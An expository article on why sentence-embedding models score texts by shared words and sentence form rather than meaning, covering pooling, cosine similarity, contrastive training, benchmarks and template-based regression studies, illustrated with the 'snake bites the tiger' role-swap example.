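# Structural Bias in Embedding Similarity: Shared Words, Word Order and Meaning in Sentence Encoders

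## How sentence encoders score similarity

A sentence encoder is a neural network that maps a text of any length to one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, and software uses the angle between two vectors to measure how close the texts are in meaning. Search engines, duplicate detectors, clustering tools and the systems that fetch documents for chatbots all rely on this measure. Its known weakness is structural bias, a tendency for the score to reflect shared words or sentence form even where these conflict with meaning.

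Three short sentences from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) show the problem. The paper presents a tool for editing the meaning of a sentence in a controlled way.

- Source: "The snake bites the tiger."
- Paraphrase: "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent."
- Foil: "The tiger bites the snake."

The paraphrase describes the same event as the source in almost entirely different words. A foil is a text that shares most of its wording with a source text but differs from it in meaning. The foil here keeps every word of the source but exchanges who does something and who undergoes it, an edit called a role swap. A score that reflected meaning would place the paraphrase closer to the source than the foil is.

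### From text to one vector

The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Nearly all current encoders are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. The output is one context-dependent vector per token, so "tiger" gets different vectors in the source, where it follows "bites", and in the foil, where it precedes that word.

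Older methods such as GloVe store one fixed vector per word, regardless of the sentence. With these methods, the source and the foil in the snake and tiger example have the same word vectors and therefore the same average. An encoder that averages its token vectors can tell the two sentences apart only through what its layers add to each token's vector.

Pooling then reduces the token vectors to one. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared three ways of doing this on BERT, a language model from Google: averaging all the token vectors, taking only the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text, and taking the largest value in each dimension. They trained each version on human similarity scores and measured its agreement with held-out human scores. Averaging scored 87.4 out of 100, the start marker 86.6 and the maximum 69.9. Averaging became the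 default and is still common. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, use it for every model they compare.

Many recent encoders start from decoders, the kind of language model used in chatbots. A decoder normally processes text from left to right, so each token's vector reflects only that token and those before it. Only the last token's vector reflects the whole text. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this as a reason to use that vector alone, as the widely used Qwen3 Embedding models do. The alternative is to remove the left-to-right restriction and average the token vectors, as Okada and colleagues do with their decoders.

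Pooling the outputs of an ordinary language model does not give good embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's token vectors without further training and got a mean agreement of 54.8 with human judgments over seven test sets. Averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, got 61.3. Training BERT on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, raised the figure to 74.9. Most later encoders use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

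### From two vectors to a score

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² · √Σ vᵢ²)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. For **u** = (3, 4) and **v** = (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real embeddings have many more dimensions. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models whose embeddings have from 384 to 4,096 dimensions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the cosine is just the sum of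 the products.

Cosine similarity gives each dimension equal weight. If a few dimensions record who bit whom and hundreds of others record the topic, the topic can easily dominate the score. Reimers and Gurevych found that BERT vectors without fine-tuning did badly under cosine but beat GloVe on average when a small classifier learned how to weight the dimensions. So a poor cosine score does not prove that the information is missing from the embedding.

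The same cosine can also mean different things in different models, since some encoders assign fairly high cosines to unrelated sentences. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) therefore adjusted each model's scores by its average over 250,000 random sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.8 between the source and the foil means little unless it is compared with the cosine between the source and the paraphrase.

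### Encoders and pairwise models

A pairwise model, usually called a cross-encoder, compares two texts more directly than a sentence encoder does. It takes both texts at once and outputs a single score. Attention runs across the two texts, so the model can compare "snake" before "bites" in one with "snake" after "bites" in the other. A sentence encoder computes each text's vector without using any information from the other text.

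Pairwise models are slow on large collections because they must run once for every pair of sentences. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes n(n − 1)/2 = 49,995,000 runs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on 2019 hardware. Their encoder needed 10,000 runs, which took about 5 seconds, plus a hundredth of a second for the cosines. They also estimated that a pairwise model would take over 50 hours to match one new question against the 40 million on Quora, while stored embeddings and a good index reduce this to a few milliseconds. Search systems need encoders because the documents' vectors can be computed in advance, so each query requires only one run of the network and some arithmetic.

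An encoder can be less accurate than a pairwise model. With Reimers and Gurevych's best training recipe, the smaller BERT scored 88.3 on a standard similarity test as a pairwise model and 85.4 as an encoder. With less training data, the two were level. The gap was wider on a harder task, judging whether two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty make the same point. When the models had no training on the topic, the pairwise model scored 57.2 and the encoder 50.7. Reimers and Gurevych attributed this gap to attention, which lets the pairwise model compare the two arguments word by word.

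Many systems use both. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a popular software library, suggests fetching the 100 best matches with an encoder and re-ordering them with a pairwise model. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) presents a family that includes both types for this purpose. The second stage can move a foil down the list, but it cannot recover a paraphrase that the encoder ranked 101st, so structural bias in the first stage can still exclude good matches.

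### Shared words and shared form

"Structural" similarity can mean two things, and the snake and tiger sentences mix them.

One is lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, whatever their order. Li and colleagues measure it with the Jaccard formula. They put each sentence in lower case, strip the punctuation and treat the remaining words as sets A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

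The source gives the set {the, snake, bites, tiger}, in which the repeated "the" counts once. The paraphrase gives {a, tiger, is, being, bitten, by, serpent}. Only "tiger" appears in both, and together the sets hold ten different words, so the overlap is 1/10 = 0.1. The measure is crude because "bites" and "bitten" count as unrelated, as do "snake" and "serpent". The foil's set is identical to the source's, so its overlap is 4/4 = 1.0. Li and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.40 between sentences and their ChatGPT-written paraphrases, and about 0.90 in PAWS, a collection of deliberately similar-looking pairs.

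The other is sentence form, the grammatical pattern apart from the words that fill it. The source and the foil are both active sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, while the paraphrase is in the passive. When Li and colleagues write of "structural" similarity they mostly mean overlap, which is what they measure. But the foil matches the source in words and in form alike, so a high score for it cannot show which of the two is responsible. Other sentences can pull them apart:

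| Compared with "The snake bites the tiger" | Lexical overlap | Same form | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger bites the snake | 1.0 | yes | no |
| A tiger is being bitten by a serpent | 0.1 | no | yes |
| The tiger is bitten by the snake | 0.43 | no | yes |
| The banker signs the letter | 0.14 | yes | no |

The banker sentence shares only its pattern and the word "the" with the source. If an encoder placed it nearer to the source than it placed the serpent sentence, sentence form would be the most likely explanation. If only the first row scored too high, shared words would be the better explanation, though words and form could also be acting together.

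### How researchers grade encoders

The standard test is semantic textual similarity, or STS, in which people rate pairs of sentences and researchers check whether the model's scores agree. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) describe the 0-to-5 rating scale in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. A 5 means two sentences say the same thing, such as "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they are completely dissimilar. For most of the data, five crowd workers rated each pair, and the average served as the correct score. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) shows that pairs with the same average can differ widely in how much the raters agreed. Cer and colleagues also assembled the STS Benchmark, a still widely used set of 8,628 English pairs from news, captions and forums.

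Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank all n pairs once by human score and once by cosine, and take the difference d between each pair's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Papers often multiply it by 100, as in the figures above. Only the order counts, which suits a score whose absolute level varies from model to model.

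An encoder can score well on STS and still have structural bias. Cer and colleagues included a baseline that records only which words occur in each sentence and takes the cosine of the two records. In the snake and tiger example, it scores the foil 1.0 and the paraphrase 0.19. Yet its average correlation with human scores was 53.7 (Pearson's, which the contest used instead of Spearman's), good enough for 23rd place among 44 competing entries. The baseline does well because sentences that share words usually share some meaning, and because STS sets contain few pairs like the source and the foil. Chiang and colleagues measured average word overlap, on a scale that runs to 100, at 55.8 for STS Benchmark pairs and 92.9 for the near-copies in their own test.

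One exception in the 2017 contest closely resembles the snake and tiger example. The sentences "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" have a Jaccard overlap of 0.75. Human raters scored their similarity at 1.8 out of 5, while five of the top systems scored it between 3.2 and 5.0. Several of these systems combined hand-built features with neural networks, so they were not strictly sentence encoders, but the error is the same.

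Since 2022 most developers have reported results on *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), a broader suite that initially gathered 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task, including search, clustering, classification and STS. Its multilingual successor has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, according to *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The breadth proved necessary because models with similar STS scores could differ widely on search. In the 2022 results, one version of the encoder SimCSE scored 79.1 on STS and 21.8 on search, while a model built for search scored 78.1 on STS and 50.3 on search.

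An average over so many tasks is still a poor measure of any particular kind of error. Opitz and Michail call such suites a "macro lens" and contrast them with the "micro lens" of small, focused tests. Frank and Afli (2026) make a similar objection to the single score in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*. When they had a language model paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the test texts, the scores of 11 encoders on English data fell by 8.4 points on average. Without the translations, the drop was still about 4.6 points, and its size varied between models in ways that one overall score would hide.

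### Related texts and equivalent texts

A high score for a foil is a mistake if the score is meant to measure similarity of meaning rather than relatedness. Cer and colleagues illustrate the difference with the words "night" and "day", which are closely related but not very similar. The source and the foil are also related, since both concern a snake, a tiger and a bite. They are not equivalent, because if one is a true report of a single bite, the other is false.

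For some uses, people want relatedness. Someone searching for fights between snakes and tigers would want both sentences. Chiang and colleagues note that a sentence and its negation differ in meaning for a paraphrase task, but a search tool may reasonably treat them as similar. Zhang and colleagues distinguish similarity, where the two texts have the same role, from relevance, where one text is a query and the other a candidate answer.

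Other uses need sentences to have the same meaning. A news archive that deleted reports as duplicates because of their high cosine similarity would lose one of two reports about different events. A system that retrieved the foil to answer "What did the snake bite?" would return a sentence in which a different animal does the biting.

A foil deserves some credit even on a scale of equivalence, as the 1.8 for the canoe pair shows. Scoring a foil above a paraphrase is a clearer sign of error. If the score is supposed to measure sameness of meaning, an encoder is wrong to place "The tiger bites the snake" closer to the source than the serpent sentence. No threshold can fix this, because any cut-off low enough to admit the paraphrase also admits the foil.

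## Why averaging and contrastive training favour shared words

Average pooling and contrastive training, two common steps in building a sentence encoder, can each produce structural bias. Neither makes the bias inevitable, but the arithmetic of both explains why shared words so easily produce a high similarity score.

### Averages of fixed word vectors

Suppose every word has one fixed vector, as in GloVe, and a sentence of n words gets the average of its word vectors:

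**a** = (1/n)(**x**₁ + **x**₂ + … + **x**ₙ)

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the source and the foil have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) reports that shuffling the words of sentences did not change their averaged embeddings.

The cosine of two averages has a useful expansion. For texts with token vectors **x**ᵢ and **y**ⱼ,

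cos(**a**, **b**) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ **x**ᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ **y**ⱼ‖)

The score is the sum of the dot products between every token vector in one text and every token vector in the other, divided by a normalising factor. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when the two point the same way, so a word that occurs in both texts adds a large term. A word that occurs twice in each text adds four such terms, one for each matching pair.

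The snake and tiger sentences show how much this matters when each distinct word has a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The source contains "the" twice and three other words once each, so its summed vector has length √(2² + 3) = √7. The paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", contains "a" twice and six other words once each, so its summed vector has length √(2² + 6) = √10. The source and the foil have a dot product of 7, of which 4 comes from "the", so their cosine is 7/7 = 1. The source and the paraphrase share only "tiger", so their cosine is 1/√70, or about 0.12.

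Real word vectors are not all at right angles. If the pairs snake/serpent and bites/bitten each have a cosine of 0.8, the paraphrase's product sum rises to 2.6 and its cosine to about 0.31. Setting the vectors of "the", "a", "is", "being" and "by" to zero helps more.

| Word vectors | Source and foil | Source and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| All words unrelated | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Snake/serpent and bites/bitten at 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
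| The same, with grammatical words at zero | 1.0 | 0.87 |

Good word vectors come close to the last row. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, found that as they tuned word vectors for sentence similarity, the vectors of articles and prepositions shrank sharply relative to those of nouns. But the middle column never changes. Averaging fixed word vectors gives a role swap a cosine of 1, the maximum, so a paraphrase can at best tie with it.

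### What attention and position information add

A transformer does not keep word vectors fixed, but attention by itself does not solve the problem. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. Nothing in the calculation refers to where a token stands. Reordering the input therefore gives the same output vectors in the new order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this for a single layer, in the form

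SelfAttention(**PX**) = **P** · SelfAttention(**X**)

where **X** holds the token vectors and **P** is any reordering of them. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof layer by layer to a whole network. Averaging the outputs then removes the last trace of order. Without position information, "tiger" would still get a vector that depends on its context, but the context would be the set of other words in the sentence, which is the same for the source and the foil.

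Developers break the symmetry by adding position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. Decoders' left-to-right attention also breaks it, even without position encodings, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Encoders built from decoders lose this second source of order if every token can attend in both directions, and they then depend on position encodings alone.

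Once the network has position information, it can give "snake" before "bites" a different vector from "snake" after it. How different is a matter of training. A simplified calculation shows how large the difference must be. Split each embedding into a part of length 1 that records the words and a part of length r, at right angles to it, that records who did what to whom. Let the source and paraphrase agree on the second part, and let the foil's second part be unrelated to theirs. If s is the cosine between the word parts of the source and the paraphrase, then

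cos(source, paraphrase) = (s + r²)/(1 + r²)

cos(source, foil) = 1/(1 + r²)

The paraphrase scores higher only if r² is greater than 1 − s. When s is 0.87, r² must exceed 0.13. When s is 0.31, r² must exceed 0.69, which means that information about who did what makes up more than 40 percent of the embedding's squared length. The encoder therefore has to give more weight to roles when a paraphrase shares fewer words with its source.

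Nothing in the architecture provides that weight. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) reviews earlier work by Sinha and colleagues, who trained language models on text with the words shuffled. The models still did remarkably well on tests of syntax and meaning, though later work found some tasks that do need word order. These results suggest that a network can learn much about language from which words occur together.

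Some modern encoders also combine words in a nearly additive way. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the embeddings of 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore", from the embeddings of their two parts. For encoders from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, adding the parts gave a mean cosine of 0.772 with the true embedding. The best learned method, a linear regression that can treat the first and second word differently, reached 0.868. Two-word compounds are much simpler than sentences with a subject and an object, but the result suggests that adding word embeddings is a fair first approximation even for encoders with attention and position encodings.

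The token-pair expansion also holds for any encoder that averages, provided the vectors are the last layer's outputs. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) uses a related idea to trace similarity scores back to pairs of tokens. In Sentence-BERT, pairs of identical interjections, "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no", had high relevance. In plain BERT with averaging, a pair of punctuation-like markers that BERT adds to every text, whatever its meaning, consistently ranked among the most relevant.

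### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training usually minimises a quantity called the InfoNCE loss, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a source text x with a matching text x⁺ and m other texts x₁⁻ … xₘ⁻, all with embeddings f(·) of length 1, the loss is

L = −log [ e^{f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ} / ( e^{f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ} + Σᵢ e^{f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ} ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right match among m + 1 candidates. The temperature τ, often set to 0.05, controls how sharply a small difference in cosine changes that probability. The other texts, or negatives, normally come from the same training batch because the model has already computed their embeddings.

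An encoder that ignores word order can bring this loss almost to zero. In a batch of 256 pairs, the source has its serpent paraphrase as the match and 255 negatives. If every negative resembles "The banker signs the letter", with two uses of "the" and three words unrelated to snakes, and all words weigh the same, each negative has a cosine of 4/7, or 0.57, with the source, against 0.31 for the paraphrase. The loss is then about 10.8, worse than the 5.5 from guessing uniformly. The encoder can fix this without representing who bit whom, by shrinking the vectors of the grammatical words to zero. The paraphrase's cosine then rises to 0.87, the negatives' cosines fall to 0, and the loss drops below 0.00001, which leaves training almost nothing to correct.

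Adding the foil to the batch raises the loss to about 2.7. An encoder that ignores word order cannot reduce the loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because it always scores the foil at least as high as the paraphrase. Training examples like the foil, which resemble the source but must be embedded far from it, are called hard negatives. Without them, an encoder can reach a low loss using word overlap and a few synonyms.

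Real training sets can look much like the batch of bankers. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, two of which were turned into encoders by contrastive training. Many of the matching pairs share much of their wording, and the batches mix topics, so the negatives are generally about a different topic.

Some methods use the same sentence twice as the matching pair, with random parts of the network switched off so that the two embeddings differ a little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *SNCSE* that this teaches encoders to confuse similar wording with similar meaning, since matching pairs always share their words and non-matching pairs rarely do. They compared 5,000 sentences with their own negations. With SimCSE, an encoder trained in this way, the cosines peaked at about 0.93, compared with 0.30 for random pairs. Their own encoder, before they added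 a remedy, peaked at 0.98, which left almost no room to tell a negation from an exact copy, although it scored higher than SimCSE on the standard STS sets (78.21 against 76.25). It took its embedding from a single token instead of averaging, so average pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

The same reasoning has been applied to models that match images with captions. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard test collections, and most models lost little accuracy in finding the right image. The collections contain few captions that describe different scenes in similar words, so a model can find the match without knowing which person or object is doing what. The team argued that contrastive training poses the same matching task and therefore does little to make a model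 learn word order.

### What the research on shortcuts proves

A shortcut is an easy feature that lets an encoder solve the training task without learning harder features. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, studied when the InfoNCE loss permits shortcuts. They treat each input as built from several independent features. An encoder suppresses a feature if changing its value leaves the distribution of embeddings the same, and distinguishes a feature if different values always map to different regions of the embedding space.

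Their first proposition concerns the loss as the number of negatives grows without limit. If each feature is spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embeddings, then for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. This is possible because a single rich feature can make both terms of the limiting loss small, so the encoder does not need to represent the others. One term is small when matching pairs land close together, and the other is small when embeddings as a whole spread out evenly.

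This result describes what the loss allows, but it does not predict which of the equally good encoders training will find. Its assumptions also fit language poorly, since the words of a sentence and the roles they play are not independent. The team's experiments, all on images, address some of what the proof leaves open. They trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour, the easy feature, and worse at shape and texture. In another set, with handwritten digits pasted over photographs, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits, which were again the easy feature, and worse recognition of the photographed objects.

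Harder negatives improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A second proposition explains why. If the match and all the negatives share the same value of some feature, any encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses that feature. By the same reasoning, training a text encoder with only reordered copies as negatives would push it to disregard which words occur, which would be a worse fault than neglecting their order.

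Later work treats the basic effect as established. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, starts from the premise that a model trained to tell examples apart uses whichever feature lowers the loss most easily. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) connect the effect to text embeddings, citing Robinson and colleagues. The extension from images to sentences still rests on analogy and on the behaviour of models such as SimCSE, and has not been proved for language.

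### Why raw cosines are hard to read

The token-pair expansion shows why some encoders give unrelated texts a high cosine. Suppose all token vectors contain a common component **μ**. Then every pair of tokens, related or not, adds ‖**μ**‖² to the sum, while the remaining components partly cancel. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, worked out the expected cosine for two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, treating the tokens as independent draws:

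E[cos] ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

Here ρ is the strength of the varying components relative to that of **μ**, so a small ρ means a strong common direction. The predicted cosine rises with text length. With the simulation's settings, which give a ρ of about 41, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.11 for two unrelated texts of five tokens each and 0.71 for two of 100 tokens each, even though the vectors are random and carry no meaning.

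In four language models for code, the difference in length alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in similarity between Python programs and their versions in other languages. In CLIP, an image and text model trained contrastively, length had almost no effect after averaging. The problem is therefore most serious for ordinary language models used as encoders.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found a similar divide among 19 encoders. In nine of them, a few directions held much of the variance. For these nine, other ways of comparing vectors beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct answers, and removing the dominant directions let cosine make up most of the difference. For the other ten, which included almost all the contrastively trained encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001.

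Yet contrastive training does not guarantee that cosine values are easy to interpret. Tacheny's *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six popular trained encoders on the STS Benchmark. They ranked the pairs about equally well, with correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. Human raters scored 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of all pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5 percent for all-mpnet-base and 82.6 percent for e5-base. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating between 0.189 and 0.763, depending on the encoder. This is compatible with Parupudi's finding, probably because a component common to all embeddings raises every cosine without adding to the variance between embeddings.

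Cosine scores can mislead without a baseline, as Nagar and colleagues' results on compound words show. The sum of two word vectors had a cosine with the compound's embedding of 0.891 in BERT and 0.852 in Google's encoder. But random pairs of compounds also score high in BERT, so its higher cosine doesn't show that it is more additive. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the sums' scores were separated from those of random pairs, Google's encoder reached 0.824 and BERT only 0.289.

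The simplest correction is to estimate a baseline b from random pairs, as Chiang and colleagues did, and subtract it. Dividing the result by 1 − b puts unrelated texts at 0 and identical ones at 1. A cosine of 0.80 then becomes 0.20 if the baseline is 0.75, and 0.79 if it is 0.05. Tacheny instead fitted an increasing curve from cosines to human ratings for each encoder. Among pairs accepted at a cut-off of 0.8, the share that people also rated at 0.8 or higher ranged from 29.0 to 73.4 percent across encoders before the fitting, and from 78.9 to 85.9 percent after it.

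Both corrections preserve the order of scores, so neither can move a foil back behind the paraphrase.

### How well order-blind encoders do on standard tests

Static embeddings ignore word order because they encode a sentence by averaging stored word vectors, but they are used in practice because averaging is very fast. Interest in them revived in 2024 and 2025 with WordLlama, which reuses the input vectors of Meta's Llama language models, and Model2Vec, which derives its word vectors from an existing encoder. *StaRSE* (2026) presents a static embedding model for Russian.

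Wada and colleagues built their model from GTE-base, a full encoder. For each of 150,000 words, they ran GTE-base on 100 sentences containing the word and averaged the word's output vectors. They then compressed these vectors, dropping the few strongest directions, and tuned them so that averaging the word vectors in each sentence would reproduce GTE-base's similarity scores. On one STS set, their model took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 52.7 seconds for GTE-base.

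Their comparison gives rank correlations with human ratings for the STS Benchmark and for SICK, a set of sentence pairs built to test how models combine words into sentence meanings. The last column averages scores on the 33 MTEB datasets that use single sentences.

| Model | Type | STS Benchmark | SICK | MTEB, sentence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | full encoder | 88.0 | 83.9 | 72.94 |
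| GTE-base | full encoder | 86.0 | 79.4 | 71.51 |
| SimCSE | full encoder | 84.2 | 80.8 | 62.75 |
| MiniLM-L6 | full encoder | 82.0 | 77.6 | 65.95 |
| Wada and colleagues | static | 79.2 | 68.0 | 63.76 |
| WordLlama | static | 77.0 | 67.0 | 60.40 |
| Model2Vec | static | 76.8 | 65.7 | 62.37 |
| fastText (older) | static | 56.5 | 60.1 | 53.68 |

An encoder that ignores word order gives "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" the same embedding. Such an encoder still scores within 6.8 points of its teacher on the most widely used similarity test, and it beats SimCSE on the MTEB sentence tasks. Word order accounts for only part of the 6.8-point gap, because a full encoder also uses context in other ways, such as picking the right sense of "bank".

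This does not mean that GTE-base ignores word order, but an STS score in the high seventies is no evidence of sensitivity to it, and even a score of 86 comes mostly from information that survives shuffling. The gap between Wada and colleagues' model and its teacher widens to 11.4 points on SICK, where the way words combine matters more. It is about 12 points over all 56 MTEB datasets, many of which use longer documents. They expect their model to struggle on tasks that depend on understanding long context.

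Full encoders also track shared vocabulary closely on this kind of data. Singh and Agarwal correlated the distances between embeddings with the word overlap of sentence pairs from a 2012 STS set. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.68 for averaged word vectors, 0.61 for MiniLM and 0.56 for a Qwen encoder. Some of this correlation is justified, since sentences that share words usually share meaning.

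## What moves the score in constructed sentences, and what human raters say

A correlation between word overlap and cosine similarity in ordinary text cannot show whether a shared subject, verb or topic raises the score. To separate these effects, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated sentences from templates so they could vary one part at a time. Similarity scores from the trained encoders they tested depended mainly on the nouns naming the participants, and hardly at all on which participant did what.

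The comparison covered three encoders. Two of them, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, came out in 2021 and were trained on more than a billion sentence pairs from sources such as Reddit conversations and duplicate questions. The third was plain BERT with average pooling and no training for sentence similarity.

### Regression on template sentences

The simplest template produces sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes." Its five slots are an article, one of eight nouns, one of two adverbs, one of four verbs, and a full stop or exclamation mark. Filling the slots in every possible way gives 256 sentences, which form 32,640 pairs.

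Nikolaev and Padó computed the cosine of each pair and rescaled the results so that every encoder's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a linear regression:

z = b₀ + b₁·(same article) + b₂·(same adverb) + b₃·(same verb) + b₄·(same punctuation) + b₅·(same subject)

Each bracket is 1 if the two sentences share the item and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient is how many standard deviations the cosine rises when a pair shares that item and nothing else changes.

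| Shared item | mpnet | distilroberta | plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Variance explained | 67% | 71% | 48% |

The coefficients add up, so particular pairs are easy to compare. "The cat quickly vanishes." and "A cat slowly moves!" share only their subject, and for mpnet the regression predicts a score 2.26 standard deviations above that of a pair that shares nothing. "The cat quickly vanishes." and "The planet quickly vanishes." share everything except the subject, yet their total is only 0.07 + 0.33 + 0.74 + 0.24 = 1.38. In plain BERT the order is reversed, 1.27 against 2.24, and a shared full stop raises the score more than a shared verb does.

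A second template has a subject and an object, as in "The dog slowly chases the cat," and produced 672 sentences and 225,456 pairs. This time the regression had a separate term for each way two sentences can share nouns. The table gives mpnet's coefficients relative to pairs with no noun in common.

| Nouns shared with "The dog … the cat" | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the same roles | The dog … the cat | 2.98 |
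| Both, with the roles swapped | The cat … the dog | 2.85 |
| Subject only, same role | The dog … the tree | 1.44 |
| Object only, same role | The tree … the cat | 1.31 |
| Object only, now the subject | The cat … the tree | 1.37 |
| Subject only, now the object | The tree … the dog | 1.27 |

A shared verb adds 0.73 standard deviations to the score and a shared adverb adds 0.49. Swapping the roles lowers the score by 0.13, and replacing one of the two nouns lowers it by about 1.6. An encoder that ignored word order would show no drop for the swap, and mpnet comes close to that. The result held with a second set of nouns, verbs and adverbs, which gave 3.19 for matching roles and 3.07 for swapped ones. With distilroberta the figures were 3.08 and 2.98.

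The two nouns also contribute almost independently. A shared subject adds 1.44 and a shared object adds 1.31, for a total of 2.75, close to the 2.85 for a swapped pair. A sum over token pairs would behave roughly this way if nouns had the longest vectors.

### Modifiers, lists and third participants

A template with long modifiers shows that the encoders do not simply count shared words. Its sentences look like "The cat whose photo was in the papers quickly chases the dog", and each uses one of four modifiers, which are four to six words long. If every word counted equally, sharing the modifier would matter more than sharing the two participants, but it does not.

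Plain BERT behaves in just that way. A shared modifier is worth 1.62, more than the same verb and the same two participants together (0.40 + 1.00). For mpnet, a shared modifier is worth 1.01, against 2.14 for the same participants in the same roles and 2.09 for the same participants swapped. The modifiers contain nouns of their own, such as "brother", "photo" and "money", so mpnet must be distinguishing the participants of the main clause from nouns elsewhere. It has evidently learned a good deal of grammar. The grammar helps it choose which words to weight, but has little influence on how it represents their roles. (The rescaling makes coefficients comparable within one template, not between templates, so 2.14 here and 2.98 earlier do not mean that the nouns lost influence.)

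Three further templates test the same idea from other sides:

- **Lists of actions.** In sentences such as "The man chases the wombat, draws the cat, and pokes the dog", mpnet's score rose by 0.93 per step of noun overlap and 0.78 per step of verb overlap. Whether a verb kept the same object had an effect more than ten times weaker than either. The man could draw the wombat and chase the cat with little change in the score.
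- **Three participants.** In sentences such as "The cat happily sells the dog to the rat", each additional shared noun was worth 0.90. Having the nouns in the same positions added 0.03, and including this term raised the explained variance from 74.4 to 74.5 percent.
- **Nouns that are not participants.** In "Abandoning the plan was a real mistake", the subject is a verb form and the predicate contains a noun. Sharing "mistake" was worth 0.99 and sharing "the plan" 1.01, while sharing "abandoning" was worth 0.82. An object pronoun such as "it" was worth only 0.44. The weight thus goes partly to nouns as such and not only to whatever fills the subject slot.

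Nikolaev and Padó attribute the pattern to the training data rather than the architecture. Questions and online conversations tend to revolve around particular people and things, while the actions they describe change more often. Two texts on the same topic therefore share nouns, and an encoder trained to match them learns to weight nouns. This explanation is plausible and fits the account of shortcuts in contrastive training, but it remains a conjecture because the study did not vary the training data.

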